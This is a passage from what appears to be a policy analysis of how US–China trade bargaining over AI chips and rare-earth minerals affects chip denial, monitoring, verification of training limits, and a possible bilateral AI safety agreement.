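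Cui proposes three rules from trade diplomacy. A standstill would bar new restrictions before and during talks, a rollback would gradually remove existing ones, and a ratchet would prevent either government from bringing them back. Chinese experts quoted by Ma in November 2026 likewise urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. A standstill that bound both governments could have stopped the American remote-access rule and China's blacklisting of MP Materials. But it could also stop a government from tightening a safety limit when AI models improve. An exception for safety would allow such tightening, but each government could then describe its next restriction as a safety measure.

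### Denial, monitoring, verification and stopping

The risks differ between the four safety tasks. Fragility here includes losing a cooperating government as well as losing a supply.

| Task | Fragility | Bargaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips to a rival | Moderate, and growing as China makes more chips | High for new rules, lower for the core controls |
| Monitoring where chips are | Low while buyers choose American chips | Moderate, but untested |
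| Verifying an agreement | High, because either government can leave | High if the agreement is tied to trade talks |
| Stopping dangerous training | High abroad, low at home | High abroad, low at home |

A mineral shortage would do little to weaken denial, since it would leave fewer chips to sell to anyone. Denial depends more on the Netherlands and Japan, whose toolmakers could supply China if their governments stopped cooperating. The right limit on chip sales also depends on the purpose of denial. According to Cui, Moolenaar proposed in August 2025 that the United States allow China only chips slightly better than the best China can make, and keep China's total computing power below 10% of America's. That limit depends on China's chipmaking ability, whereas a safety limit would depend on how dangerous the models trained on the chips could be, and so could be stricter or looser than Moolenaar's.

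The truce has left monitoring largely intact. Checks that time a chip's replies are inexpensive, they work for as long as the chip does, and no published US–China deal mentions them. Beijing could still ask the United States to drop the checks, and BIS could agree if it had introduced them through an ordinary rule. The Chip Security Act would make that harder. However, no American law could prevent the loss of coverage if foreign buyers turned to Huawei.

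Verification by definition requires the rival's cooperation. Either government could suspend inspections during a trade dispute, much as both have suspended and restored export controls. But it would then lose its own ability to inspect the other's data centres, so it has a reason to continue that it lacks with export controls. Inspections would be less fragile and less dependent on bargaining if their rules had their own duration, separate from the truce.

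The more strictly the United States denies China access to AI chips, the fewer Chinese AI projects it will be able to stop in an emergency. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips rented from an American cloud provider, the US government could order the provider to cut it off. It has no such power over a company that uses Huawei chips in China. A remote shut-off in exported chips would avoid this problem, but Chinese buyers would be unlikely to accept one. Cui believed that the Chip Security Act would require such a feature within a year of becoming law, although an early version reportedly ruled this out. That misunderstanding, if it is one, would make Chinese buyers less willing to accept even a simple location check.

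Domestic rules avoid most of these problems. The United States could inspect or halt AI training in its own data centres without export controls, and China would have little reason to retaliate. Because the United States leads in computing power, domestic rules could cover much of what a safety regime would need to cover without involving the dispute over minerals. American companies would still object that Chinese competitors were catching up, so a long halt might require an agreement with China.

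### Minerals and a fair AI agreement

The two governments have begun to discuss AI safety. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), a channel for reporting serious incidents. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement in Shenzhen in November but gives no terms for the guardrails.

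Beijing has made clear that it wants a say in the rules. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said the United States must first prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also called for the participants to decide jointly which matters are security threats and which are only competition. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. In September the foreign ministry responded to an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026) takes this as a sign that Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards.

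China's mineral exports could help it get an agreement that binds both countries. The United States has far more computing power, so it may see less need for an agreement and would gain more by breaking a limit on training. Without leverage of its own, China might have to accept American-designed checks on its data centres or go without an agreement. Control over minerals could let it insist on the same recorders and inspectors in American data centres, and threaten to withhold magnets if the United States broke the limit. An agreement that both governments could enforce would probably last longer than one that only Washington could enforce.

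The same leverage could also produce a bad agreement. Members of Congress would have good reason to reject terms they thought Beijing had extracted by closing car factories. American officials who accepted such terms under pressure might look for ways around them. If China cut off supplies in response to a breach, carmakers in Japan and Europe would bear part of the cost despite having no part in it. China could also save the threat for disputes over tariffs or Taiwan, which would make it a weaker guarantee of an AI agreement.

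China could reduce these problems by promising steady supplies of magnets for civilian use and withholding them only after a joint body had found a serious breach. The United States could make a matching promise about licences for chips or chipmaking tools. These would be commitments in Williamson's sense, because each government would give up some freedom to use its leverage in other disputes. Both would find this hard, since China would be limiting its best defence against new tariffs and the United States would be promising exports that many in Congress want to ban.

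Beijing has not publicly proposed anything like this. When they met in Shenzhen, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, and AsiaOne reports that China's official account of the meeting mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls. A joint body would also need reliable evidence of a breach. The network recorders and tamper-proof servers that could provide it still need years of development, and China's control over the supply of some minerals may have weakened by the time they are ready.
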